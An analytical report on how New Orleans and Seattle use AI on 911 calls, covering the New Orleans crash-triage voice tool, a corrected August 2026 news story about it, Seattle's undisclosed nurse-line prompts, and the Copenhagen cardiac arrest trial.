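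The benefit is harder to measure than the number of calls, because it goes to callers with other emergencies, who never hear the AI. An evaluator would compare how long they wait for a person during surges with and without the tool. OPCD could switch it off on randomly chosen days, as researchers in Copenhagen randomly withheld an AI's alerts from staff taking medical calls. Random selection would keep new hires, festivals and storms from distorting the result. Switching the tool off for a day would also be hard to call unethical, since the city answered 911 calls without it until 2023.

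The AI's accuracy could be measured from recordings of past calls, without an experiment. At the case study's pace, the AI would have handled about 40,000 calls by August 2026. If OPCD has kept the recordings, outside listeners could review them in a few hundred hours, judge each call without knowing how the software had sorted it, and report the results separately for each language. If they found no errors in 40,000 calls, the upper limit on errors would fall from 12 a year to about one.

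The evaluators could begin with calls in which someone said "yes" and 911 soon received another call from the same number, because those callers are the most likely to have needed a person the first time.

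## The Bourbon Street attack and other calls the system could misjudge

An outside evaluator would want to hear the 911 calls from early on January 1, 2025, when a man drove a pickup truck into the New Year's crowd on Bourbon Street. The attack happened at 3:17 a.m., according to GOHSEP's *2025 Mass Casualty Incident* (2025), the after-action report of Louisiana's homeland security office. The driver steered around a marked police car, hit people over several blocks and crashed into a stationary construction vehicle. He then exchanged gunfire with police, who killed him. Fourteen victims died and 49 people were injured. The FBI is treating the attack as terrorism inspired by the Islamic State.

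The AI answered the first two 911 calls about the attack before routing them to a person, according to the GovTech story. Fasold told the newspaper that OPCD recorded the incident as a hit-and-run crash for roughly 20 seconds. In the same story he ruled out using the AI for real emergency calls, although it had answered these two. The AI has to answer before anyone knows what a call is about, so OPCD can limit what the AI does with an emergency call but can't guarantee that it never answers one.

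The story doesn't make clear who or what chose the label. OPCD doesn't describe the tool as able to create or classify incidents, so a call-taker or dispatcher probably chose it. It was a reasonable first guess, since a truck striking pedestrians and driving on would look like a hit-and-run to a witness. Later that morning, NOPD (2025) still headed its first press release "Fatal Traffic Crash" and filed it under "Traffic Fatality/Hit and Run", although the text described the driver opening fire and named the FBI as the lead agency.

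No source shows that the 20 seconds changed the outcome. The police who confronted the driver did not need a 911 call to find him, because they were already nearby arresting someone in an unrelated case, according to Axios' *NOPD releases bodycam footage of New Year's Day attack*. It is less clear whether the delay affected ambulances. KRDO, a Colorado television station, carried a report that quotes a fire dispatcher sending crews to "a mass casualty incident" at Canal and Bourbon, but the report does not include the time between the first call and that dispatch. The public timelines are too imprecise to settle the question, since GOHSEP's 3:17 is two minutes later than the "around 3:15" in a January 10 release from NOPD (2025).

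### Why the AI got the first calls

The AI screens only calls made near a crash that is already in the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system, so it should not have answered the first calls about the attack. At least four explanations are possible.

Officers were so close that one of them may have reported the truck by radio before any bystander got through to 911, and a dispatcher could have entered it as a hit-and-run. The first two 911 calls would then have come from beside a known crash, as the rules require. This would also explain the hit-and-run label. Twenty seconds is about long enough for the AI to ask its question and for a call-taker to pick up and hear what was really happening.

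Alternatively, an unrelated crash may still have been open within 200 meters. The AI would have asked about that crash, and the software would have returned callers to the queue when they answered anything other than "yes". A call-taker would then have entered the attack as a hit-and-run and corrected it 20 seconds later. A worse possibility is that OPCD briefly mistook the calls for reports of the older crash.

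"First two" may also loosely mean the first two calls that the AI took, after a person had already answered one. A less likely explanation is that the tool worked differently at the time. When OPCD announced it in June 2023, a spike in call volume triggered it, and the general rush that night could have counted as a spike. But Fasold's statement to NTIA, published months before the attack, already describes screening calls near "a known incident".

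All but the last of these explanations require every call-taker to have been busy at 3:15 a.m., which is plausible on that date. RapidSOS, which supplies data to 911 centers, found that calls nationwide peak just after midnight on New Year's Eve and stay high into the early morning. The radio report seems the most likely explanation that fits everything Fasold said, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

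The official reviews had other aims. GOHSEP examined the state's own response and left local agencies to review theirs. Louisiana's attorney general ordered a review of how the city planned and carried out its security measures (Louisiana Attorney General, *Attorney General Liz Murrill Announces Full Review of New Orleans Security Plan*). The City Council planned to investigate contracts and spending on street barriers (Axios, *Leaders seek answers after Bourbon Street attack*, 2025). The consulting firm Teneo recommended closing nine blocks of Bourbon Street to vehicles (Axios, *Bourbon Street should be for pedestrians only, counterterrorism expert says*, 2025).

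OPCD's records could settle this. Anyone can request 911 recordings, radio traffic and CAD printouts through the city's portal, according to Orleans Parish Communication District's *Request Public Records*. OPCD might withhold some of the audio because the attack led to a criminal investigation. But a CAD printout with the time of each entry would probably show whether the attack was in the system before the first 911 call, and whether another crash was open nearby.

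### What a repeat call can add

The attack also illustrates the main objection to filtering repeat calls. One caller on Bourbon Street might have seen the truck hit two people, another a victim a block further on, and a third the gunfight. If the AI had asked whether they were calling about the crash, all three could truthfully have said yes, even though two of them would have known something that 911 did not.

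Recordings from other attacks show how much later callers can add. After a shooting at a Louisiana movie theater, one man told 911 that he had heard six or seven shots, another pleaded for more ambulances, and a woman described a wounded girl walking out, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *911 calls describe harrowing scene after La. theater shooting*. The second call from the mother of the missing boy in New Orleans, which raised the priority of the search, is a quieter example. (The crash-triage tool would not have screened either kind of call.)

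But more calls do not always give a clearer picture. When a lone gunman opened fire at Fort Lauderdale's airport, calls from frightened passengers helped persuade dispatchers that there might be several gunmen, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Audio of 911 calls reveals confusion during Florida airport shooting* reported. A filter would not have solved that problem, because accurate and mistaken witnesses can both answer "yes".

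How much a later caller can add about an ordinary crash depends on how many people have already spoken to a call-taker. If the crash itself caused the surge in calls, call-takers have usually heard from several witnesses before the AI takes its first call, and the ninth caller probably has little to add. But if call-takers are busy with something else, such as a storm or New Year's Eve, the AI may get the second call about a crash, when OPCD has heard from only one person, who may have driven past at speed.

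The system has some protection against a wrong address. If the first caller's mistake put the crash more than 200 meters from its real location, callers at the scene are outside the circle and wait for a person. If the mistake is smaller, the AI reads out the wrong location, and a careful caller will say "no" and go back to the queue. A call-taker would ask where the crash was, but the AI only asks callers to confirm a location, and someone who hears the word "accident" might say "yes" without noticing that the AI named the street below the expressway instead of the expressway itself.

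No one knows how often the tool loses useful information. Carbyne's figures most plausibly mean that it diverts 39 witnesses a day. If one in 20 of them knew something that no other caller reported, OPCD would lose about two such reports a day, and if one in 500 did, it would lose one about every two weeks. Both shares are invented. OPCD's audit could not have measured the real one, because a recording that ends shortly after "yes" doesn't include what the witness would have said next.

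### The instruction to stay on the line

OPCD's safeguard is that the AI tells callers to stay on the line if they have more information. That should work for a man who saw one of the drivers pull a gun, since he knows the gun matters and will probably want to tell someone.

It is less reliable for a woman who noticed a child in the back of one of the cars. The AI has told her that 911 is aware of the accident, but not what 911 knows about it. She can't tell whether earlier callers mentioned the child and may well assume they did.

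To stay on the line, she also has to be willing to wait for a call-taker to come free, and OPCD's description of the message includes no estimate of how long that will take. Someone who called out of a sense of duty and has just heard that they can hang up has little reason to stay.

Call-takers can get around both problems by asking callers what they saw. On the day of the Bourbon Street attack, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and a guest called 911 about the noise and smoke. "We have that call," the dispatcher told her, and then asked whether she had seen who did it, according to KTNV's *Craziest thing I've ever seen*. She hadn't, so the call added nothing to what the police knew. If she had, she could have said so when asked, without having to work out that the police needed a description.

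The AI could do something similar with a second question, such as "Do you see a fire, a weapon or anyone trapped?" The software would still need to recognize only a "yes", which would now send the caller to a person. Each call would take a few seconds longer, and more callers would stay in the queue, so the tool would save less time. OPCD could also text witnesses who hang up and ask them for a picture. Carbyne's system already lets callers share photos and video, according to the September 2025 minutes of OPCD's board. OPCD's explainer mentions neither measure.

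### Four hard calls

In each of the following cases, the call would wait unanswered in the queue without the AI. OPCD tries to call back people who give up in the queue, but not those who say "yes" and hang up.

Stephen Wood, a Northeastern University professor and former helicopter paramedic, thinks the biggest risk is that the system will mistake a second crash nearby for one already reported. In Northeastern Global News' *911 gets an AI assist* (2026), he recalls treating a critically injured person when someone nearby reported a similar injury. Dispatchers first assumed it was the same incident. Then one of them wondered why anyone would call 20 minutes later, with helicopters already circling the scene, and it turned out to be a different crash.

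In New Orleans, the AI would name the location of the first crash. A caller who knows that the second one is around the corner should say "no" and return to the queue after losing only a few seconds. A passing driver who doesn't know the street names may say "yes" and hang up, and dispatchers would not learn of the second crash until someone else reported it. The plain queue is safer in this case because the driver, after waiting perhaps a minute or more, would speak to someone who asks for the location. That person could still confuse the two crashes, as the dispatchers in Wood's story did, but would have a chance to notice the difference.

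In Wood's story, the timing revealed the second crash. OPCD's published conditions include a distance but no time limit, so a crash still open in CAD after an hour could presumably still trigger the question. Most passers-by call soon after a crash, so sending later callers straight to the queue would reduce this risk while still letting the tool divert most of the calls it is meant to.

An injured person could say "yes" and hang up. The AI tells this caller to stay on the line, but someone in shock may take in only that 911 knows about the accident. Carbyne advertises the product partly as a way to reassure callers that help is on the way. That reassurance is useful for a bystander but risky for someone who is bleeding, because OPCD may have sent only the police if the first caller reported a minor collision with no injuries.

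In the plain queue, a callback could have corrected the mistake. The harm is limited if the caller stays at the scene, where the crew will find them, but greater if they walk away with a head injury. People in a crash and people watching it can both truthfully answer "yes" to the AI's present question, so it could reduce the risk by first asking whether the caller is hurt or was in one of the cars.

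Wood gives the example of someone who calls 911 and pretends to order a pizza because an abusive partner is listening. He worries that an AI would take the order literally and suggest a restaurant. The New Orleans tool shouldn't do that. A pizza order is not a "yes", so the caller goes back to the queue for a person. Silence should have the same result, because Fasold says the default is to send a call to a human. In both cases, the AI delays the caller by only a few seconds.

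The AI's question about an accident gives an abused caller a better cover story than pretending to order a pizza. With her partner in the room, a woman might say "yes, the accident outside" to explain why she is on the phone. If she can stay on the line, she will reach someone who may hear that something is wrong, but if her partner makes her hang up, the software has already recorded her as a crash witness and nobody calls back. A callback to an abandoned call could also put her in danger if he hears the phone ring, but OPCD would at least learn that someone had wanted help and not got it.

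The system could also misjudge a panicked caller who says "yes" to anything. Suppose a man whose wife has stopped breathing answers the system's question by shouting, "Yes, yes, please hurry, she's not breathing!" If the software accepts only a bare "yes", he goes back to the queue. If it accepts any answer containing the word, it treats him as a crash witness. OPCD hasn't explained which it does.

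Even in the second case, he will probably reach a person, because he wants an ambulance and has no reason to hang up until someone promises him one. He is then about as well off as if he had waited in the queue, and perhaps better off if some of the witnesses ahead of him have left the queue. The danger is that he mistakes the AI's reply for that promise. The voice is obviously not human, according to GovTech, but callers are not explicitly told they are speaking to an AI. If he hears that 911 is aware, he may put the phone down to start chest compressions, believing an ambulance is on its way to his wife.

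## The August 2026 news story and its correction

News outlets had reported on the crash-triage tool months before the August story. The Times-Picayune described it in the spring, in the story that GovTech republished, and Hoodline's *'Robot' On The Line* (2026), an AI-assisted article, covered the same plans on April 8. Both led with the AI agent that OPCD wants for 311, which may be why the 911 tool attracted little notice. In May, Fasold explained on the radio when the AI answers calls. On July 17, the television station Fox 8 ran a report in which he said the program was there to support emergency workers, not eliminate them, according to News Talk 96.5 KPEL.

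### How the story spread

The Shreveport Times, a newspaper in northern Louisiana, then published Tyler's *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026), whose full headline ended "instead of a human." The article is dated July 28, but Fasold says the newspaper posted it late on August 6. The Wayback Machine, an internet archive, saved a copy at 11:03 that morning, so "late" is not quite right. July 28 may be when the newspaper created the page. The article's web address is worded as a question about whether New Orleans is using AI instead of human dispatchers, so an earlier headline may have been a question.

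OPCD's staff noticed the article early on Friday, August 7. Fasold issued a statement that day, and OPCD published its explainer on August 8. OPCD said it had been trying unsuccessfully since Friday morning to reach the reporter and the newspaper's editors.

Other outlets had picked up the story by then. *New Orleans Will Use AI To Answer 911 Calls* (2026), a post on the technology forum Slashdot, repeated the headline and much of the text on August 8. On August 9, *New Orleans uses AI to help manage 911 emergency calls* (2026), from the Pakistani broadcaster ARY News, said the US was "set to introduce" the technology. The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek also ran versions similar to the original, according to Axios.

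Some outlets reported the story accurately before the newspaper did. On August 7, Scott relied on the Fox 8 report and wrote that the AI does not answer every 911 call. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) followed two days later. TechSpot credited the original story with noting that the tool would not replace dispatchers, which was a little generous because Tyler had written only that the AI would not handle emergency calls.

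On Monday, August 10, senior editors at USA Today, which OPCD describes as the newspaper's parent company, agreed to change the article. The revised version went up at 1:04 p.m. Three minutes earlier, the Christian broadcaster CBN had published *Major US City Becomes First in Country to Hand 911 Calls Over* (2026).

At first the newspaper said only that it had updated the story "to include more information." On August 11 it apologized in an email to OPCD and in an editor's note, where it conceded that the original "did not meet our editorial standards" and promised a review. Orleans Parish Communication District's *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026) reproduces the note and Fasold's reply. He thanked the newspaper for acting, "however belated" the step, and said repairing the harm to public trust would take time. OPCD had demanded a retraction,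 but the newspaper instead rewrote the article, which still carries the July 28 date.

### The original and the revision

The table compares the two versions with OPCD's own account.

| Point | Original article | Revision of August 10 | OPCD's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline claim | AI will answer "instead of a human" | "Limited AI use" could speed up responses | AI answers only when every call-taker is busy |
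| Status | "Currently testing" | In use for two years | In use since fall 2023 |
| Calls affected | Calls about one incident, with no stated limit to crashes | "Mainly" car crashes, within 200 meters | Only car crashes, within 200 meters |
| Caller who answers "no" | Goes to a human | Goes back to the queue for a human | Goes back to the queue for a human |
| AI on 311 | In use since April | No mention | Still in development |

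The headline was misleading because it left out the condition that the AI answers only when no call-taker is free, which suggested that OPCD was getting rid of its call-takers. Without the AI, these callers would be waiting in the queue. "Instead of a human" is literally true of some calls, since a witness who says "yes" and hangs up has spoken only to the AI. The revision still opens by telling readers that they may hear an AI "instead of a human voice."

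The phrase "currently testing" made a tool that had been running for nearly three years sound like a new experiment. OPCD does test AI on other kinds of calls, away from the live system, but Tyler was describing the tool that callers hear. The mistake also made the story seem more urgent than it was, because residents who believed the change was still coming had a reason to call their council member at once.

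The error about 311 probably came from the GovTech story Tyler cites. Its headline calls New Orleans the "latest to answer nonemergency calls with AI," although according to the text the change is still months away. Both the GovTech story and Tyler's original omit the condition that all call-takers must be busy. Contacting OPCD would probably have cleared up both points.

OPCD says the reporter never tried to contact the agency. The original article is consistent with that, since it quotes nobody from OPCD and its statement that the AI will not handle emergency calls closely matches one in the GovTech story. Tyler credits GovTech for the 311 figures and the trade site Police1 for a passage on bias, so OPCD overstated its case when it said the article had no sourcing. But the article gives no source for its central claims, that OPCD was testing the tool and changing how it handles calls.

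The original article correctly explained that many people call about the same incident, that the AI asks whether the caller is one of them, and that anyone who says no goes to a human. Anyone who finished the article would therefore have known that the AI does not take over every emergency. Its warning about accents was also reasonable. The passage on bias was less relevant because it concerned predictive policing, in which software uses past police records to forecast where crime will occur. The crash-triage tool doesn't do that, and the revision drops the passage.

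In the revised article, Tyler now attributes the explanation of the tool to the "Orleans Parish Police Department," although it came from OPCD. The article also still says that callers who answer "yes" can receive "information or updates." According to OPCD, they hear only that 911 is aware of the crash and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or know more. The description of the procedure is copied almost word for word from OPCD's explainer, including a sentence with a missing verb. The correction therefore brought the article into line with OPCD's account, but it added no independent evidence about how the tool works.

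### What other outlets added

The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, made claims that the original story did not. In *Major U.S. City Is Handing Its 911 Calls Over To AI*, Salinas wrote that the tool "went live in late July" after a test on the 311 line. The launch date probably comes from the July 28 date on Tyler's article, and the claim of a test probably comes from the mistaken statement that AI already answered 311. OPCD actually started with 911 and has not yet put an AI agent on 311.

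Salinas also wrote that the AI decides which calls need a human right away and which it can handle alone. OPCD says the tool cannot judge urgency. The product's name probably contributed to this error, since Tyler had defined triage as "analyzing and prioritizing emergency calls."

Fasold gave two conditions for using the AI, a nearby crash and no free call-taker, and both have to hold at once. Salinas changed the meaning by reporting them as "two situations" in which OPCD mainly uses the AI. If either condition were enough, a man calling about a heart attack miles from any crash would get the AI whenever all call-takers were busy.

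The article ends with New Orleans officials saying that the system can work with human oversight, careful training and strong cybersecurity. This closely resembles a general remark about AI triage that Tyler made in her own voice in her article. The later article seems to have attributed her opinion to the officials.

The claim that New Orleans was first has more support. CBN and the Daily Wire both made it, and Fasold told Axios that OPCD was the first emergency call center in the country to use AI for 911 calls and was "very proud of that." But OPCD had been first in 2023, three years before the August 2026 story.

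### Objections and replies

According to Axios, worried residents called City Council members and Mayor Helena Moreno's office, who then contacted Fasold's team. Axios doesn't say how many people called. OPCD's staff spent the week countering fears that nobody would answer an emergency call.

Lost trust could add to the work the tool is meant to reduce. Someone who believes that OPCD has replaced its call-takers may hang up on hearing an automated voice, and staff would then have to call back unless the caller had already said "yes." OPCD could check for this by comparing how many callers hung up on the AI before and after August 6.

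The most detailed criticism came from an online commenter called Boxy, who says he was a 911 dispatcher for 11 years. Salinas quotes him calling AI on 911 "the worst idea you could possibly think of." Boxy gave the examples of callers who can't speak clearly, have strong accents, or pretend to order a pizza because they are afraid to say what is happening. He argued that "you need a person" because a dispatcher has to hear the tone of a call and notice what the caller leaves out.

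That is a strong argument against letting AI handle entire emergency calls. It is weaker against the New Orleans tool, which should send all three of his callers back to the queue unless they say "yes." But his point about tone still applies to callers who say it. A call-taker might notice that a woman saying "yes, the accident" is whispering or crying, while the tool, as OPCD describes it, responds only to the word "yes."

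Slashdot's readers argued about responsibility. One asked who would be held to account if someone died because of the AI. Another asked in reply who is responsible when someone dies because duplicate calls are tying up the lines, and thought that the AI could be "the lesser of two evils." A third had once called 911 in New Orleans and expected AI to be an improvement. (These are comments from strangers on a national forum, so they are a poor guide to opinion in New Orleans.)

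One Slashdot reader described trying to report a tire on a busy freeway and getting stuck in a repeating automated menu. The New Orleans tool asks a single question, so callers should not get stuck this way. But if a caller says "no" and returns to the queue while still near the crash, and every call-taker is still busy, the published conditions would allow the AI to ask again. Presumably the software marks such calls so that only a person can pick them up, but OPCD's explainer doesn't mention this.

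Most experts who commented worried less about the present tool than about what might follow it. Stephen Wood, the former helicopter paramedic, told Northeastern Global News that the AI was "not replacing, but augmenting" the work of dispatchers, but he doubted that AI could handle more complex calls. For example, some callers say a patient has "the sugar" when they mean diabetes, and software may miss what a suicidal caller means.

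Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a law fellow at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group in Washington, said that AI could help sort calls but warned of "mission creep," such as an agency ending up letting AI handle 911 calls entirely or collecting more data than it needs. Her first concern has some basis in New Orleans, because OPCD has already explored other uses in a test environment. OPCD has promised not to extend the tool until it can ensure that the tool works, but OPCD will make that decision itself and hasn't said what evidence would be enough. The American Civil Liberties Union of Louisiana said that it was not currently looking at AI on 911 calls but was watching the use of police drones.

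In the GovTech story months earlier, Nick Mattei, a computer scientist at Tulane University, had suggested a reason for the unease. People choose to buy doorbell cameras and voice assistants for their own homes, but the government chose this system for them, and someone with an emergency can't choose another 911 center. Mattei still thought that "very well-contained applications" could free up public resources.

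Fasold told Audacy that OPCD uses the tool because callers with more serious emergencies would otherwise be on hold. He also rejects the idea that the agency wants to replace people with computers. OPCD has been trying to fill call-taker vacancies for as long as it has used the tool, which supports his claim. A more realistic worry is that the city might use the tool as a reason to leave some of those jobs unfunded. That would be a poor reason, because the published figures suggest the tool saves about a third of one full-time employee's work.

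The reaction does not seem to have changed how OPCD uses the AI. Axios's August 13 article mentions no council vote or new city policy, and OPCD described the same conditions to Fox News in late August. In the spring, neither Fasold nor the Tulane researchers knew of any city policy on AI in emergency response.

### Telling the public and telling the caller

Some of the criticism in August was about secrecy. Roughly speaking, OPCD has been open with the public about its AI system but has not told callers when they are talking to it.

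The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD) was open about using the tool. Its June 2023 announcement, published months before the tool went into service, named AI in the headline (OPCD, 2023). News coverage followed in July 2024, and Mondaq's *AI Triaging Tools Used In 911 Calls* (2024), a short note on a site for legal and business analysis, called it the first reported use of its kind in the country. Fasold also described the tool in a federal publication that year.

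Still, most people don't read agency press releases, and the 2023 release described a somewhat different system. OPCD published its plain-language explainer only after the Shreveport Times article. The surprise in August suggests that many residents had never heard of the tool.

Callers are not explicitly told that they are speaking to an AI, according to GovTech, though the voice is obviously not human. A calm caller will probably recognize a machine, but someone who is in shock, hard of hearing or beside a busy road may not.

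This matters most when a caller volunteers something important. Suppose a man answers, "Yes, and there's a child in the back seat," and hangs up. If he thinks he was talking to a call-taker, he will assume that someone at 911 now knows about the child. His words are on a recording, but OPCD doesn't say that anyone listens to these recordings in time to help the crew. If he knew he was talking to a machine, he might stay on the line to tell a person.

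Adding a few words, such as "this is an automated system," would take a second or two. Some people might hang up when they hear this, and each of them would need a callback. OPCD could try the wording on some calls and compare how many callers hang up and how many stay to give more information.

OECD's *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure* also confuses informing the public with informing callers. It is an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor labels the entry's summary and reasoning as AI-generated and warns readers not to report its contents as the OECD's official views.

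The headline is wrong, because OPCD had announced the tool in 2023. The summary underneath claims more narrowly that OPCD used the AI for three years "without informing callers." This is closer to the truth, although callers do hear an obviously artificial voice. The summary also correctly says that the tool mainly deals with duplicate reports near known car accidents, which many August headlines did not say.

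The entry classifies the system as an "AI Hazard," meaning that it could plausibly cause harm, rather than an "AI Incident," because no actual harm had been reported. The label is defensible, given the risks to injured callers who hang up and to victims of a second crash nearby. But the entry bases it on known flaws in AI voice systems in general, and some of these, such as inventing facts, are much less of a risk for a tool that plays a fixed question and listens for one word.

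"Without public disclosure" would better describe Seattle, where AI had been analyzing emergency calls for more than two years before the public learned of it.

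## Seattle's AI that listens to medical emergency calls

The Seattle Fire Department began using AI on live 911 calls in December 2023, soon after New Orleans did, but its system never speaks to callers. It analyzes every medical call while a person handles it, and sometimes displays a message suggesting that the person transfer the caller to a nurse line in Texas. Beekman (2026) made this public in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, published in the Seattle Times on June 14, 2026.

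Corti, a Danish company, makes the system. Researchers in Copenhagen tested an earlier system of the same kind in a randomized trial. Seattle and Copenhagen use the word "dispatchers" for the people who question medical callers, which is the job of call-takers in New Orleans.

### How a call-listening system works

The software receives the audio of a call at the same time as the call-taker. Speech recognition turns the conversation into text, and a model trained on past calls estimates the probability of a particular condition from patterns of words that tend to go with it. If the probability passes a set threshold, a message appears on the call-taker's screen.

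In Copenhagen the condition was cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far. In a hypothetical call, "he fell down" might raise the probability slightly, and "he's making a snoring noise" half a minute later might push it over the threshold for an alert. The call-taker could then ignore the alert or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician.

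Seattle's system may respond to a caller's pace and tone as well as their words. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told a City Council committee in September 2026 that it does, according to Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. Relying on tone is risky because some people sound calm in an emergency, and what counts as a calm voice varies between languages.

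The two cities also use the technology for opposite purposes. A false alert in Copenhagen could send an ambulance unnecessarily, while a mistaken prompt in Seattle, if the call-taker follows it, can delay an ambulance that someone needs.

Transcription is the first step in such a system, and it is among the tasks that emergency communications professionals would give to AI first, according to a survey of 740 of them described by Carey (2026) in *Survey*. The survey found that 42% of 911 centers were using, piloting or only evaluating AI.

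### The nurse line

Seattle's Fire Department began transferring some callers to the nurse line in 2022 to keep people with minor problems from tying up ambulances. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the line. The nurses can give advice, arrange virtual care, send the caller to a clinic in an Uber or order an ambulance. Scoggins told the council that calls were rising rapidly and that the department had a limited number of crews to send, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026).

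The same year, the department changed AMR's contract so that ambulances ordered by nurses no longer had to meet the city's time standards. Callers can wait hours for these ambulances, and the city doesn't track how long. Scoggins told the committee that these calls are "now out of our system."

Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance in 2022 after being transferred to the nurse line, even though she called 911 back several times. She never received care and was later found dead in her apartment. AMR settled her estate's lawsuit in the summer of 2026. The AI prompts played no part in her case, because the department introduced them in December 2023, but the same relaxed rules apply to callers the AI now suggests transferring.

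Chris Lombard, an assistant fire chief, told the Seattle Times that the prompts were meant to help call-takers identify nurse-line calls more consistently. Call-takers can ignore a prompt without penalty. In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase in transfers. A department spokesperson later corrected the figure to 32%.

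Neither number shows whether the additional transfers were right. Call-takers may now be catching minor cases they used to miss, or they may be transferring people who need an ambulance. The increase may also have other causes, since the published accounts describe no comparison group without the prompts.

The prompts also failed in their stated purpose of making call-takers use the nurse line consistently. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that call-takers still used it at different rates, perhaps because some follow the prompts and others don't. But he also said that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls. That is hard to reconcile with the differing rates, unless he meant only that the software runs reliably.

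### Secrecy and the 2019 memo

In late May 2026, two months after the Seattle Times began asking, the department confirmed that it had introduced the AI without telling callers and without public review. Its website didn't mention the system. OPCD, by contrast, had announced its tool months before launch.

People in the industry could have known about the AI, because Corti advertised its work in Seattle. Besides the 2024 news release, a promotional video featured the department's lead dispatcher, and in 2025 the department demonstrated the technology to visitors from the Coast Guard, Dallas, Alaska and Taiwan. The Urbanist, a nonprofit news site, mentioned a Fire Department test of Corti in an article about the city's AI plan. It described the test as audio analysis of non-emergency calls, so a resident who read the article would not have guessed that AI was analyzing emergency calls.

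Corti's chief executive has written that AI has given cities like Seattle "real-time, data-driven support" since 2019. But Lombard says the department at first used the AI only on completed calls, to check whether call-takers had asked the right questions. Staff can review only a small share of calls by hand. Both accounts could be partly true, since the department rebuilt its call-taking process with custom Corti software at about that time, and call-takers may have used that software on live calls without AI prompts.

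In 2019, the year the department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti, a technology officer in the city government warned in a memo that AI on medical calls could treat people unequally based on accent, disability and race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). She recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public. These recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere," Beekman wrote in a November story republished as The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). The department had four years to act on them before the first live prompts.

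In the spring, Lombard told the Seattle Times that the department's approach was conservative, that the call-taker "still has the ultimate authority" and that patients' confidential information was not at risk. Corti said that it doesn't own the Seattle data and may not use it to train models for other customers. These replies address control and privacy, but not the technology officer's main concern. A call-taker can overrule a bad prompt only if she notices that it is bad, and if she finds a caller's speech hard to follow, she may make the same mistake as the software.

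Lombard also promised openness, and the department has since been more open about another Corti product, which transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a pilot of at least six months, starting in August 2026. Crews tell patients about the transcription, and patients can refuse it. Crews also take their own notes and check the software's output against them. The assessment does not cover the 911 system, which arguably needs an assessment more than the transcription product does, because an error in a call can affect whether an ambulance comes.

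In November 2026, experts called on the department to suspend the AI on 911 calls until it completes a public evaluation. The case for this is fairly strong, because call-takers transferred patients to the nurse line before the AI existed and could do so again. But if the prompts caused the 32% increase, a suspension would send some of those calls back to ambulance crews that are already stretched. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was more cautious in June, saying it wasn't clear whether the AI was a good thing or a bad one.

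In May, Lombard had no figures on whether the AI, which costs about $260,000 a year, improves outcomes for callers. At the September hearing, officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the program but didn't immediately give details. The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, was more concerned about the ambulance waits. He wants the city to track them and consider time limits, which some other cities with nurse lines already have. AMR would have to agree, because it signed a new five-year contract in 2025.

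### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's emergency medical service ran its trial from September 2018 to December 2019. The trial used the same model as an earlier Danish study, which Beekman describes as research on Corti's AI. Sayre, Seattle's medical director, co-authored the trial, so he knew its results long before his department introduced live prompts.

Whenever the model's estimate passed the threshold for cardiac arrest, a computer randomly determined whether the call-taker would see the alert. The researchers later used Denmark's cardiac arrest registry to identify the patients who had been in cardiac arrest, and compared how many of these cases call-takers had recognized with and without the alert. After they excluded false alerts, repeat calls and cases in which someone had already started CPR (chest compressions to keep blood moving), 654 of the 5,242 randomized calls remained.

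| Result | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests that the call-taker recognized | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Calls in which the call-taker began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

The difference in recognition was 2.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.15). The 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from a loss of about 1.6 points to a gain of about 6.8. The trial therefore found no clear benefit from alerts, but it does not rule one out.

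The trial also had little chance of finding one. The researchers planned for 712 calls, based on a 10-point difference between the model and call-takers in their earlier study. But because the trial included only arrests that the model had detected, it may have selected the more obvious ones. Call-takers recognized 90.5% of these without an alert, so alerts could improve recognition by at most 9.5 points. Among all 1,110 confirmed arrests in the calls that the model processed, call-takers recognized only 77.5% and the model 85%, but an alert can't help call-takers recognize an arrest that the model also misses.

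Better call-taking might achieve more than the model did. *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia* reports that, in data from 2016, call-takers recognized 71% of cardiac arrests in Copenhagen, 83% in Stockholm and 96% in Oslo. The gap between Oslo and Copenhagen is more than three times the gap between the model and Copenhagen's call-takers in the trial, though the three services may differ in their patients and callers as well as their methods.

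### Why an accurate model may change little

In Copenhagen, more than four in five of the model's alerts were false, because cardiac arrests are rare. The model processed 169,049 calls, of which about 168,000 did not involve an arrest. It classified 97.4% of those correctly, but the other 2.6% produced nearly 4,400 false alerts, compared with about 940 correct ones.

A call-taker who has seen several false alerts has good reason to wait for the caller's next answer before sending a physician. Call-takers never recognized 22 of the 318 cardiac arrests in the group with visible alerts, even with the warning on the screen.

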